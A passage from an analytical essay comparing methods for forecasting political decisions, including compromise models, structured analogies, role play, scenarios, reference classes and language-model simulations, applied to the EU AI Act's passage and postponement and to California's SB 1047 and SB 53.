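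Bueno de Mesquita expected his model to do best where the EU had no existing policy, because governments had to bargain seriously in those cases. The results for the 37 such disputes support this, but they depend on how he measures influence. When he replaced equal influence with the formal voting index for disputes under qualified majority, the new model and the weighted mean were both off by 19.7 points. He accepts that Achen's finding holds for EU disputes as a whole. Golub adds that some of the data in the 2011 test appear to include estimates for missing positions, which makes the results hard to interpret.

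A game of threats may predict better in conflicts or hostile takeovers, where Bueno de Mesquita has mostly used his models. For EU regulation, an average of the actors' positions is a sensible default, and a forecaster should ask for evidence from new cases before using a more elaborate model. Such evidence is scarce because researchers have mostly tuned and compared these models on the same few hundred disputes.

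### Before there is a proposal

All these models require a Commission proposal and the governments' positions on it. They predict where a clause will end up, and the dataset includes only disputes that reached an outcome. It is often easier to predict whether the Council will adopt a proposal at all, since about 89% of its negotiations on legislative proposals between 1976 and 2009 ended in adoption. It is harder to predict whether the Commission will propose a law, and the models can't do this. A forecaster trying to predict in 2019 whether the EU would regulate AI had no positions to average, because the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021.

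Actors' positions may change even after a law is proposed. For the GDPR's maximum fine, averaging the positions in January 2013 would have given about 2% of turnover. By 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, the unweighted mean of the three institutions' figures was 3%, closer to the final 4%. The compromise model takes positions as given, so to anticipate Parliament's shift, a forecaster in 2013 would have had to ask what might change each actor's position.

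## Experiments comparing analogy, role play and scenarios

Most people forecast a political decision by recalling a similar case, imagining how the parties will react to one another, or writing out ways events could unfold, rather than by using a table of every actor's position, power and salience. Researchers have scored forecasts made in all three ways against real outcomes, though few of their cases involved regulation.

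### Structured analogies

People often reason badly from analogies. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a comparison with Milford Haven, a Welsh port that had not been operating long enough to show whether it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their forecast, and they designed a procedure to prevent this.

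An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes, and recruits at least five experts who are likely to know similar cases. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible before considering how closely they match the situation. The expert then lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list. The administrator derives the forecast by a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

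For example, an expert considering a federal AI licensing bill might list the recombinant DNA bills of 1977, the privacy bill of 2022 and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and rate them 7, 6 and 3. The rule would forecast failure, because the DNA bills have the highest rating and they failed.

Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so the experts would not recognise them. For each one, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

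| Conflict | Random choice, % right | Unaided experts, % right | Structured analogies, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding on new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
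| Supermarket chain offered a sales scheme | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries disputing a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

The average gain is 14 points, but about three-quarters of it comes from the sports and dam disputes. Without them it would be about 5 points. The experts' 97 forecasts with analogies covered only eight events, so luck in the choice of events could matter a lot.

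Experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. That figure is based on 23 forecasts, or about three per conflict. Years of experience in conflict management did not help, nor did discussing the problem with colleagues.

Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random. When experts asked for analogies could not think of any, the researchers counted their forecasts as unaided judgement. The comparison is therefore partly between people who knew of similar cases and people who did not.

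In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule applied to the same analogies was right 45% of the time.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, tested a looser version on two government schemes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. Experts who recalled analogies but made their own forecasts were 8.4% more accurate than unaided experts. A group of five who pooled their analogies over dinner improved on unaided judgement by 54.4%, but this was only one group. The experts were also forecasting how many people would take up a scheme, not whether a government would adopt one.

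### Acting out the parties' roles

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, describes a more laborious method. In a typical session, two pairs of people read about their roles and the situation, prepare for 20 minutes, and then negotiate across a table until they agree or run out of time. Each player writes down the decision separately. The forecaster runs about ten sessions and uses the share that ended in a given decision as the probability of that decision.

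In one of Armstrong's cases, the US Food and Drug Administration had recommended that the company Upjohn withdraw its drug Panalba, as a group of medical scientists had unanimously advised. Armstrong asked 83 groups to play Upjohn's board. None withdrew the drug, and 76% chose to keep selling it and fight the authorities, as Upjohn did. Only 34% of 64 people, mostly economists, had predicted that choice. When another 71 people were asked what they would do as individuals, 2% chose to keep selling the drug and fight.

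Across five cases, role players reached the real decision 56% of the time, and people who gave opinions predicted it 16% of the time. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared methods on eight conflicts. Students acting out the roles were right 62% of the time, against 32% for students using their own judgement and 31% for game theorists. The study tested the game theorists' forecasts, not computer models like Bueno de Mesquita's.

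Armstrong identifies the main weakness of such experiments. Researchers may choose interesting past cases whose outcomes would surprise experts, which makes expert opinion look worse than it is. This seems to have happened in his experiments, since opinions were right 16% of the time and a random choice among the options would have been right 25% of the time. In Green's larger set, unaided judgement was about as good as chance, so the bias was probably smaller. Green had also added three conflicts of a kind that game theorists preferred, to check whether the original selection had been unfair to them. The bias cannot explain the result for the 1982 dispute between American football players and team owners, because Armstrong published his forecast of a strike before it began. Role players had predicted the strike in 60% of sessions, compared with 27% of people giving opinions, but there were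 only ten sessions.

Another of Armstrong's tests casts doubt on forecasting by listing actors and their aims. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the cases and asked them to discuss the situation from the parties' point of view, without acting it out. Their forecasts were almost the same as those of people who had never seen the descriptions. The improvement from role play came from the interaction, in which each side had to respond to what the other did.

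Role play suits disputes between two parties, such as a company and its regulator. Armstrong found that it had no advantage where there were many parties. From 1936 to 1984, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict presidential nominees. They were right in 8 of 12 contests, the same number as opinion polls taken at about the same time. A law that must pass two chambers of Congress, or a Council of 27 governments, is more like a convention than a dispute between two parties.

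### Scenarios and totals above one

Companies and governments write scenarios partly to reduce overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether this works while collecting forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Their probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he then had them judge more detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

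Tetlock calls experts who apply one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes were the better forecasters in the main study, but in this exercise the total of their probabilities reached 2.09. When Tetlock had everyone bring the total back to 1, the foxes did not return to their first estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, foxes who specialised in the topic were the worst affected.

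Suppose a forecaster gives a new AI law a 20% chance of passing. Asked about four separate routes to the law, the forecaster finds each plausible and gives each 15%. The routes add up to 60%, which with the 80% chance of failure makes 140%. Scaling the total back to 100% gives the law a 43% chance. If the law fails, the Brier score rises from 0.04 to 0.18. The Colorado forecast avoided this error by counting each later route only where the earlier ones had failed. Setting the overall probability first and then dividing it among the routes also prevents it.

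One limit of the experiment is that Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy on that question. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that scenarios of change inflated probabilities more than scenarios of continuity did, and calls the evidence on accuracy limited.

### The forecasting tournaments

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, sponsored four yearly tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that randomly assigned volunteers to training courses or to none. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. In the first year, volunteers who learned to write and question scenarios did 11% better than untrained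 volunteers, and those who learned about probability did 10% better. The gains in later years ranged from 6% to 12%, and the training never took more than an hour.

Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so scores on yes-or-no questions are double those on the 0-to-1 scale used for the MONITOR Act. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first-year gain was from about 0.21 to 0.19.

The results of the tournaments and Tetlock's exercise are mostly compatible, because the volunteers and the experts did different things. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, explain that the scenario course encouraged people to imagine more futures but also warned them against the errors Tetlock had recorded, which were overpredicting change and giving probabilities that total more than 1. The volunteers then forecast well-defined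 events, usually a few months away, and did not have to write a branching scenario for each one.

The volunteers may therefore have gained more from the warnings than from the scenarios. Mellers and colleagues found that the probability course, which involved no scenario writing, helped more than the scenario course. Chang and colleagues found no difference between the two in a smaller group. They report that the team merged the courses after the first year, so the later results can't separate their effects.

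### Reference classes and mechanisms

The probability course taught people to begin with a reference class, which is the record of similar past cases. Green and Armstrong retell an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team designing a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

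A forecaster can get a starting probability from a reference class by counting how many past projects ran late, without a theory of why they did. Process tracing gives reasons to change an estimate but rarely a frequency to start from. Structured analogies fall between the two, because the expert counts very few cases but chooses them for their similarity.

In the fourth year of the tournaments, trained volunteers could tick a box for the principle behind each forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average standardised score of 0.17, where lower is better. Those that cited "know the power players and their preferences" scored 0.36, about the same as forecasts that cited no principle (0.37). This is only weak evidence against forecasting from actors, because the volunteers chose which boxes to tick, and one who ticked the box about powerful people may only have thought of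 a president's name.

A forecaster must also decide which past cases count as similar. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the American claim before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had nuclear weapons, 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 17% of Middle Eastern countries did. All three figures are far below the near-certainty of the official assessment, so the choice of comparison group hardly mattered. It matters more for regulation, because most bills in Congress fail while most European Commission proposals pass.

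A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to combine the two methods, starting from the rate in a reference class and updating it with knowledge of how Congress works. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, counted 558 AI bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. Suppose the forecaster judges that committee approval is ten times as likely for a bill that will become law as for one that will not. A bill with committee approval then has about a 20% chance of becoming law.

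### Language models as forecasters and as actors

Le and colleagues also tested whether language models can predict what will happen to AI policies. For 99 bills whose outcomes were known, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of adopted and failed bills that a method identifies correctly. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rule based only on whether the bill is in the US Congress | 0.86 |
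| Language model given the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model also given earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several model agents whose answers are combined | 0.96 |

The simple rule is a reference-class forecast, and it did better than a model that read the whole bill. Information about earlier events, which is closer to process tracing, gave a small advantage over the rule. That advantage may be overstated, because the researchers audited the event data and found that 229 events came from analyses published after the date of the bill. The score of 0.96 does not measure real forecasting, because the agents ran on models trained after 64% of the bills.

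The researchers then asked which groups each policy would help or harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, one prompt that covered all the groups together scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate agents playing each group. Sixteen examples of earlier policies improved the results in eight of nine set-ups. Detailed profiles of the actors lowered one model's score from 0.61 to 0.45. Letting the agents talk for 20 rounds did not consistently improve the results, whereas Armstrong's human role players were accurate because they interacted.

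The simulated negotiations also depended heavily on the instructions. In a scenario about semiconductor export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told agents to include a partner from the other bloc, 37 of 72 did. The models in these comparisons (GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) are now old, and newer ones may play their parts better. The reference answers were another model's summaries of published expert analyses, so a high score means agreement with analysts rather than with what later happened.

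Many simulations have no such check. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies, 15 of which relied only on whether the simulated behaviour seemed plausible. *PoliticalSim* (2026), for instance, reports that more than 60% of its simulated legislators gave constituency interests, local industry and jobs as reasons for their votes. Real legislators might give the same reasons, but a simulation can reproduce these and still get the vote wrong.

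On general questions about world events, *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists a Brier score of 0.136 for the best language model in 2024, or 0.122 when it could see the crowd's forecast. Superforecasters, the top performers from tournaments like IARPA's, did better, at 0.096. Models have advanced a lot since then, so the gap may have closed. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably make it forecast that way, so a test of a model's forecasting needs events from after its training.

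### Scored forecasts of AI policy

None of these studies gives a Brier score for experts or prediction markets on AI policy questions alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses 322 questions from a prediction market, but they mix politics and policy with economics and AI. Expert panels on AI law often answer questions that nobody can score. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), for example, experts on European AI governance rated how important it was to update the rules through secondary legislation, but did not estimate the probability that the EU would do so by a certain date.

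None of these experiments compared process tracing with trend extrapolation on regulation either. The nearest evidence comes from Tetlock's long project, in which simple rules that extended the recent past beat the experts. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that even forecasters who beat chance did no better than such rules when predicting five years ahead. But his experts gave quick judgements on many topics, and he did not ask them to trace mechanisms.

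A proper comparison would need many questions. Training in the tournaments improved the Brier score by about 0.02. If two methods differ by that much on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over n questions is 0.2/√n, so the gap is twice its standard error only when n reaches 400. Congress produces enough bills for such a test, but almost all of them fail. Decisions as consequential as the GDPR are much rarer, so researchers would have to pool questions from many countries and technologies, or break each law into dated questions about its votes, deadlines and clauses.

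## The European Union's AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The EU's AI Act provides many forecasting questions tied to specific dates. The EU proposed it, nearly failed to agree on it, passed it and amended it in little more than five years. Experts also made predictions about it in 2022 and 2024.

### From proposal to law

In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, both called for a GDPR for AI. The Commission published a proposal in April 2021. It banned a few uses, such as "social scores" by governments, and imposed duties on "high-risk" systems. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimated that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Some high-risk systems stand alone and influence important decisions, such as whom to hire or admit to a school. Others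 are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and toys. Makers of both kinds must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system.

The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, the large systems behind products like ChatGPT. Governments in the Council began drafting some in 2022 and agreed their position that December, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left most of the details to the Commission. In June 2023 Parliament voted for much fuller duties for developers. Legislators were therefore already working on such rules before ChatGPT, but its release probably explains why the rules became so detailed.

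In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiations were due to end, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Mistral, a promising new French AI company, and Germany's Aleph Alpha both lobbied against the rules. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had about 47% of the population but were one government short.

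Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. All developers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and reduce them. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which preserves a little of what the three governments wanted. Germany accepted the text at the end of January 2024, and all 27 governments approved it a few days later. Someone who looked only at the size of the three opponents might have expected the binding rules to disappear. Averaging all the positions, as the compromise model does, would have pointed to a moderate version of them.

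The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans were to apply from February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, those for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk products a year later.

### Why the Commission proposed it

In *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform*, Ronit Justo-Hanani (2022) used process tracing to compare three explanations of the AI Act proposal: global economic competition, the EU's institutional structure, and the preferences of actors inside the EU. She also used the congruence procedure, which checks whether an outcome has the features a theory predicts. She concluded that all three factors together explain how the EU defined the problem, put it on the agenda and decided what to do.

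This is plausible, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. In Collier's terms, each explanation seems to have passed its hoop tests, and no evidence ruled any of them out. The study also appeared while the Act was still a proposal, so it explains what the Commission wanted, not what Parliament and the Council later agreed.

Competition is the hardest of the three to use in forecasting because it can lead to stricter or looser rules. The University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act* describes how Paul, a political scientist, studied policy documents and interviewed people involved. She argues that the Commission used its risk categories to build a competitive European market for AI that people would trust. By 2025 the Commission was citing competitiveness as a reason to loosen the same law. These opposite effects are one of Elster's opposed pairs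 of mechanisms.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung asked in August 2022 whether the AI Act would have one. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules elsewhere by choice, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act.

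Their argument for the de facto effect is based on companies' incentives. Suppose a company has made its hiring software comply with EU law, and keeping a separate version for other countries would cost €10 million a year. If the compliant version would earn €6 million a year less abroad, the company would do better to sell it everywhere, but if it would earn €15 million less, keeping two versions would be more profitable. The effect is more likely when separate versions are expensive and customers tolerate the changes. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

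These predictions about high-risk systems cannot be scored yet because the duties have not started. The evidence on general-purpose models is mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, and a company that trains one model for the whole world will probably test it once. But these companies had already voluntarily promised similar tests. Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it had kept some new models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

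The score for the de jure effect depends on the question. One question is whether any country outside the EU would have a law in force by the end of 2026 with extra duties for riskier AI systems. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March, so if "likely" means 75%, the Brier score is 0.06. If the question is whether China or the United States would adopt a general AI law on the European model, neither has so far. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to follow the EU. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, China has continued with "small steps", such as rules on labelling AI-generated content, and the United States has passed no comprehensive federal law.

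Some of their smaller forecasts were accurate. They expected negotiations to take another one to two years, and the deal came after sixteen months. They also said that legislators might add duties for general-purpose models and would probably relax a requirement that training data be "free of errors", and both happened. They could cite a draft by the French government, which chaired the Council in early 2022, as evidence for the data change.

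The popular claim that the AI Act would become a world standard, as the GDPR had, was an extrapolation from one earlier law. Siegmann and Anderljung did better by asking what companies and foreign governments would gain from adopting EU rules, but they largely assumed that the EU itself would not change. Two of their reasons for expecting the rules to spread were that they would be especially strict and that the EU was good at writing workable ones. Both reasons looked weaker by 2026, when the EU postponed its strictest duties partly because it had not finished the technical standards.

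### The experts of 2024

*Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, reports a survey of 29 European specialists conducted between April and June 2024, just before the Act entered into force. The survey was a two-round Policy Delphi, in which experts answer successive questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part, and researchers look for disagreement as well as consensus. The researchers invited 203 people, and only three of those who answered worked in industry.

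The experts rated how probable various statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. Among them, 81% thought it "likely" or "very likely" that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years. The statement that governments would severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years got an average rating of 2.68. That is a forecast of 44% if "very unlikely" means 10%, "very likely" means 90% and the steps between them are equal. Governments had not imposed such restrictions by the time the paper appeared, so the forecast would have a Brier score of 0.19, slightly better than a guess of 50%. Average agreement that companies would apply EU standards worldwide because of the Brussels effect was 3.16, close to neutral, which now looks more sensible than confidence in either direction.

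The survey contains both kinds of reasoning. The answer about the speed of AI extends a trend, while the comments often concern particular institutions. When the researchers asked what would keep the Act up to date, 84% rated money and staff for enforcement as important, more than for any of the five other factors. The experts had therefore identified implementation as the Act's weak point. But nobody asked them whether its duties would start on time, so the survey can't be scored on the question that mattered most over the next two years.

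### Would the duties start on time?

Suppose a forecaster on 1 August 2024 asks whether the EU will postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems before they start on 2 August 2026.

The best evidence for a delay was the state of the technical standards. The Act sets general requirements, such as adequate accuracy, and harmonised standards translate them into specific tests and procedures. Regulators presume that a company that follows the standards complies with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. Standards often take three years or more to write, so these were likely to be late, and if they were, companies would have to guess what the requirements meant.

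Other pressures were visible. In June 2023 more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens and Airbus had signed an open letter saying the draft Act would harm Europe's competitiveness. Von der Leyen had asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, for a report on competitiveness, and in July 2024 she promised simpler rules in her programme for a second term. Pressure from the US government was only a possibility, since Donald Trump was still a candidate. Draghi's report, which criticised the EU's digital rules, came out in September.

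There were also precedents for both a delay and an on-time start. In 2016 the EU had postponed MiFID II, a large law on financial markets, by a year because the necessary computer systems were not ready. In 2023 it had given makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet new rules, because too few approved bodies could certify them in time. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act had all started on schedule, but they depended much less on unfinished technical work.

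A forecaster might have estimated an 80% chance that the standards would be late, a 50% chance that the Commission would then propose a delay, and an 80% chance that Parliament and the Council would agree to it in time. Multiplying these gives 32%. The chance of a delay for other reasons, if the standards arrived on time, might have added 2 percentage points.

| Forecast on 1 August 2024 | Chance of postponement | Brier score |
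|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5% | 0.90 |
| Trend towards stricter digital laws | 5% | 0.90 |
| Actors and mechanisms | 34% | 0.44 |
| The five precedents, counted equally | 40% | 0.36 |

The two better forecasts still put the chance of a delay below half. Both may have benefited from hindsight, which makes it easier to remember the delayed medical device rules than the laws that took effect on time without their technical details. That summer, nobody seems to have published a forecast predicting a delay.

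Calls for a delay came the following year, after the standards bodies had missed their deadline. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. A forecaster should have given this reply little weight, because officials usually defend a deadline until they have decided to change it. The chance of a denial might have been 80% if a delay was coming and 95% if it wasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the denial would then have lowered a 50% forecast of a delay only to 46%.

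### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 as part of a longer campaign to simplify EU law. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the campaign to a November 2024 declaration by EU leaders that called for "a simplification revolution", after which the Commission put forward ten packages of amendments.

The legislators then had little more than eight months before the duties were due to start. The Council and Parliament adopted their positions in March 2026, but their first attempt at a deal failed in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They agreed on 7 May after nine hours of talks, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Agence Europe pointed out that the duties would have started without the standards if the talks had failed again.

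Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for high-risk systems | Depends on when standards or other support are ready | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Systems that a company considers exempt from the high-risk rules | No need to register them | Company must register them |
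| Use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Broader permission | Only when strictly necessary |
| Deadline for older systems to mark AI-generated content | February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| "Nudification" apps | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

They did not restore everything. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but a leaked compromise text replaced this duty with encouragement, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, although the Commission can add similar safety requirements to the separate rules on machines.

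The ban on nudification apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, came from Parliament and the Council. Around the turn of the year, people had used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make large numbers of such images, some of them of children. The timing suggests that this was a focusing event in Birkland's sense. Legislators could respond within months because they were already considering an AI bill.

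### What caused the delay?

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the amendment gives the delay in preparing standards as one of the reasons for the new dates. The standards bodies missed a second deadline in August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. These delays fit the official explanation, which therefore passes a hoop test.

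But the duties for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, although the Commission had not requested standards for them. It relied instead on the code of practice, which came out three weeks earlier. For high-risk systems, too, it had the power to write "common specifications" as a substitute for late standards. These would have been harder to write than the code, because the high-risk rules cover many more companies and products, including small firms without legal departments. Even so, the comparison suggests that missing standards did not by themselves force a delay, and that someone also had to prefer one.

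Worry about competitiveness made the Commission want lighter rules, which explains why it used the same proposal to weaken duties unrelated to standards, such as registration. European industry publicly asked for a pause, and the exemption for machinery benefits an important group of European manufacturers. Industry pressure is hard to separate from the Commission's own worry, because companies and the Commission made the same arguments.

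American pressure probably mattered less. Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's AI rules in February 2025, and that August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American companies. If this pressure had been the main cause, the EU would probably have softened the duties for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American companies. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend those duties. Pressure could still have played a smaller role, since American companies also sell high-risk systems, and Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) mentions critics who saw the deal as giving in to Big Tech.

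People who followed the general trend in 2025 foresaw the direction of the change. In May, six months before the proposal, Csernatoni (2025) described a "deregulatory shift" in EU technology policy. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision‐Making*, found "regulatory softening" in the EU, the United States and China, based on documents up to early 2025. Neither gave a probability or a date. The trend had reversed since 2024, and a forecaster who extended the new trend would have predicted the delay better than one who extended the old one. That forecaster would still have missed the new ban and the decision by Parliament and the Council to restore duties that the Commission wanted to drop.

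### Weak lock-in, or a bend in the path?

The amendment kept the original bans and the duties for general-purpose models, which were already in force. It delayed the high-risk duties, which had not begun, by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and twelve for products. Path dependence would predict this pattern, because companies and regulators had invested much less in rules that nobody yet had to follow.

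The bans might have survived without lock-in, because few companies want to defend the practices they cover. The duties for general-purpose models are better evidence of lock-in, since three large governments had opposed binding rules in 2023. By 2026 most of the leading developers had signed the code, and no group of governments had managed to reopen the question.

The restored duties also suggest that legislators amended the Act without losing their commitment to it. They could have accepted all of the Commission's cuts, but they kept the Act's structure, its categories and most of its requirements. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that little of substance changed but regards this as a failure. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has "only bought (itself) more time". If she is right, the companies that wanted lighter rules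 in 2025 will still want them in 2027.

A postponed duty may never take effect. Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it applied, and the EU postponed its law on imports linked to deforestation twice. The European high-risk rules are safer than Colorado's were, because only the Commission can propose changes to them and both Parliament and the Council have just defended parts of them. They are still open to the same pressure, since working groups are writing standards in ten areas and have finished only one.

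A forecaster in December 2026 might give a 65% chance that the duties for stand-alone systems will start on 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to law, so the Commission would have to propose a similar package by the end of March 2027 to delay the duties in time. It could propose a simple change of date as late as September, since the first postponement of the deforestation law took less than three months. Before then, the most useful sign is the number of finished standards, because the Commission used late standards to justify the last delay.

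## AI legislation in the United States, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can all pass AI laws, and a governor, a president or a court can stop one. A forecaster first has to work out where the outcome will be decided. In 2024 that was California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risks, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely.

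Lobbying narrowed the bill before it passed. An early version also covered models that performed as well as the largest ones but needed less computing. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), legislators removed that clause by the summer under political pressure. The remaining definition would have covered fewer models each year, because a model had to pass both the computing and cost thresholds and computing was getting cheaper. Analysts projected that the cost of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Under the bill, no agency could lower the $100 million cost threshold.

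After further amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Both chambers passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered.

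Newsom signs about five bills in six, so a forecaster going by that record would have given SB 1047 an 83% chance of being signed. Because he vetoed it, that forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.69. A forecaster who gave weight to the opposition from Pelosi and the companies might have said 50%, which scores 0.25.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener included these in a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

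| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Endorsement |
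| OpenAI and Meta | Opposition | Milder reservations |

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because its threshold left out small models, but he then signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold had been his main objection, we would expect him to have vetoed SB 53 too, so this explanation fails a hoop test. SB 53's lighter duties, the weaker opposition to it and the academics' report are all better explanations. Their effects are hard to separate because the report recommended the lighter duties, which in turn reduced the opposition.

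In November 2026, after SB 53, California officials proposed new measures, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Both ideas resemble parts of SB 1047 that Wiener had dropped. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his record of signatures and vetoes will be little help in predicting what happens to the proposals.

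### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Wiener passed his second bill by moving from penalties for harm towards disclosure. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found a similar pattern in other states when they studied why some AI bills attract both parties and others split them. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. None were in California or Texas.

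The parties agreed that AI needed attention. Among the legislators who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. They also disagreed about particular uses of AI, such as policing, where 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

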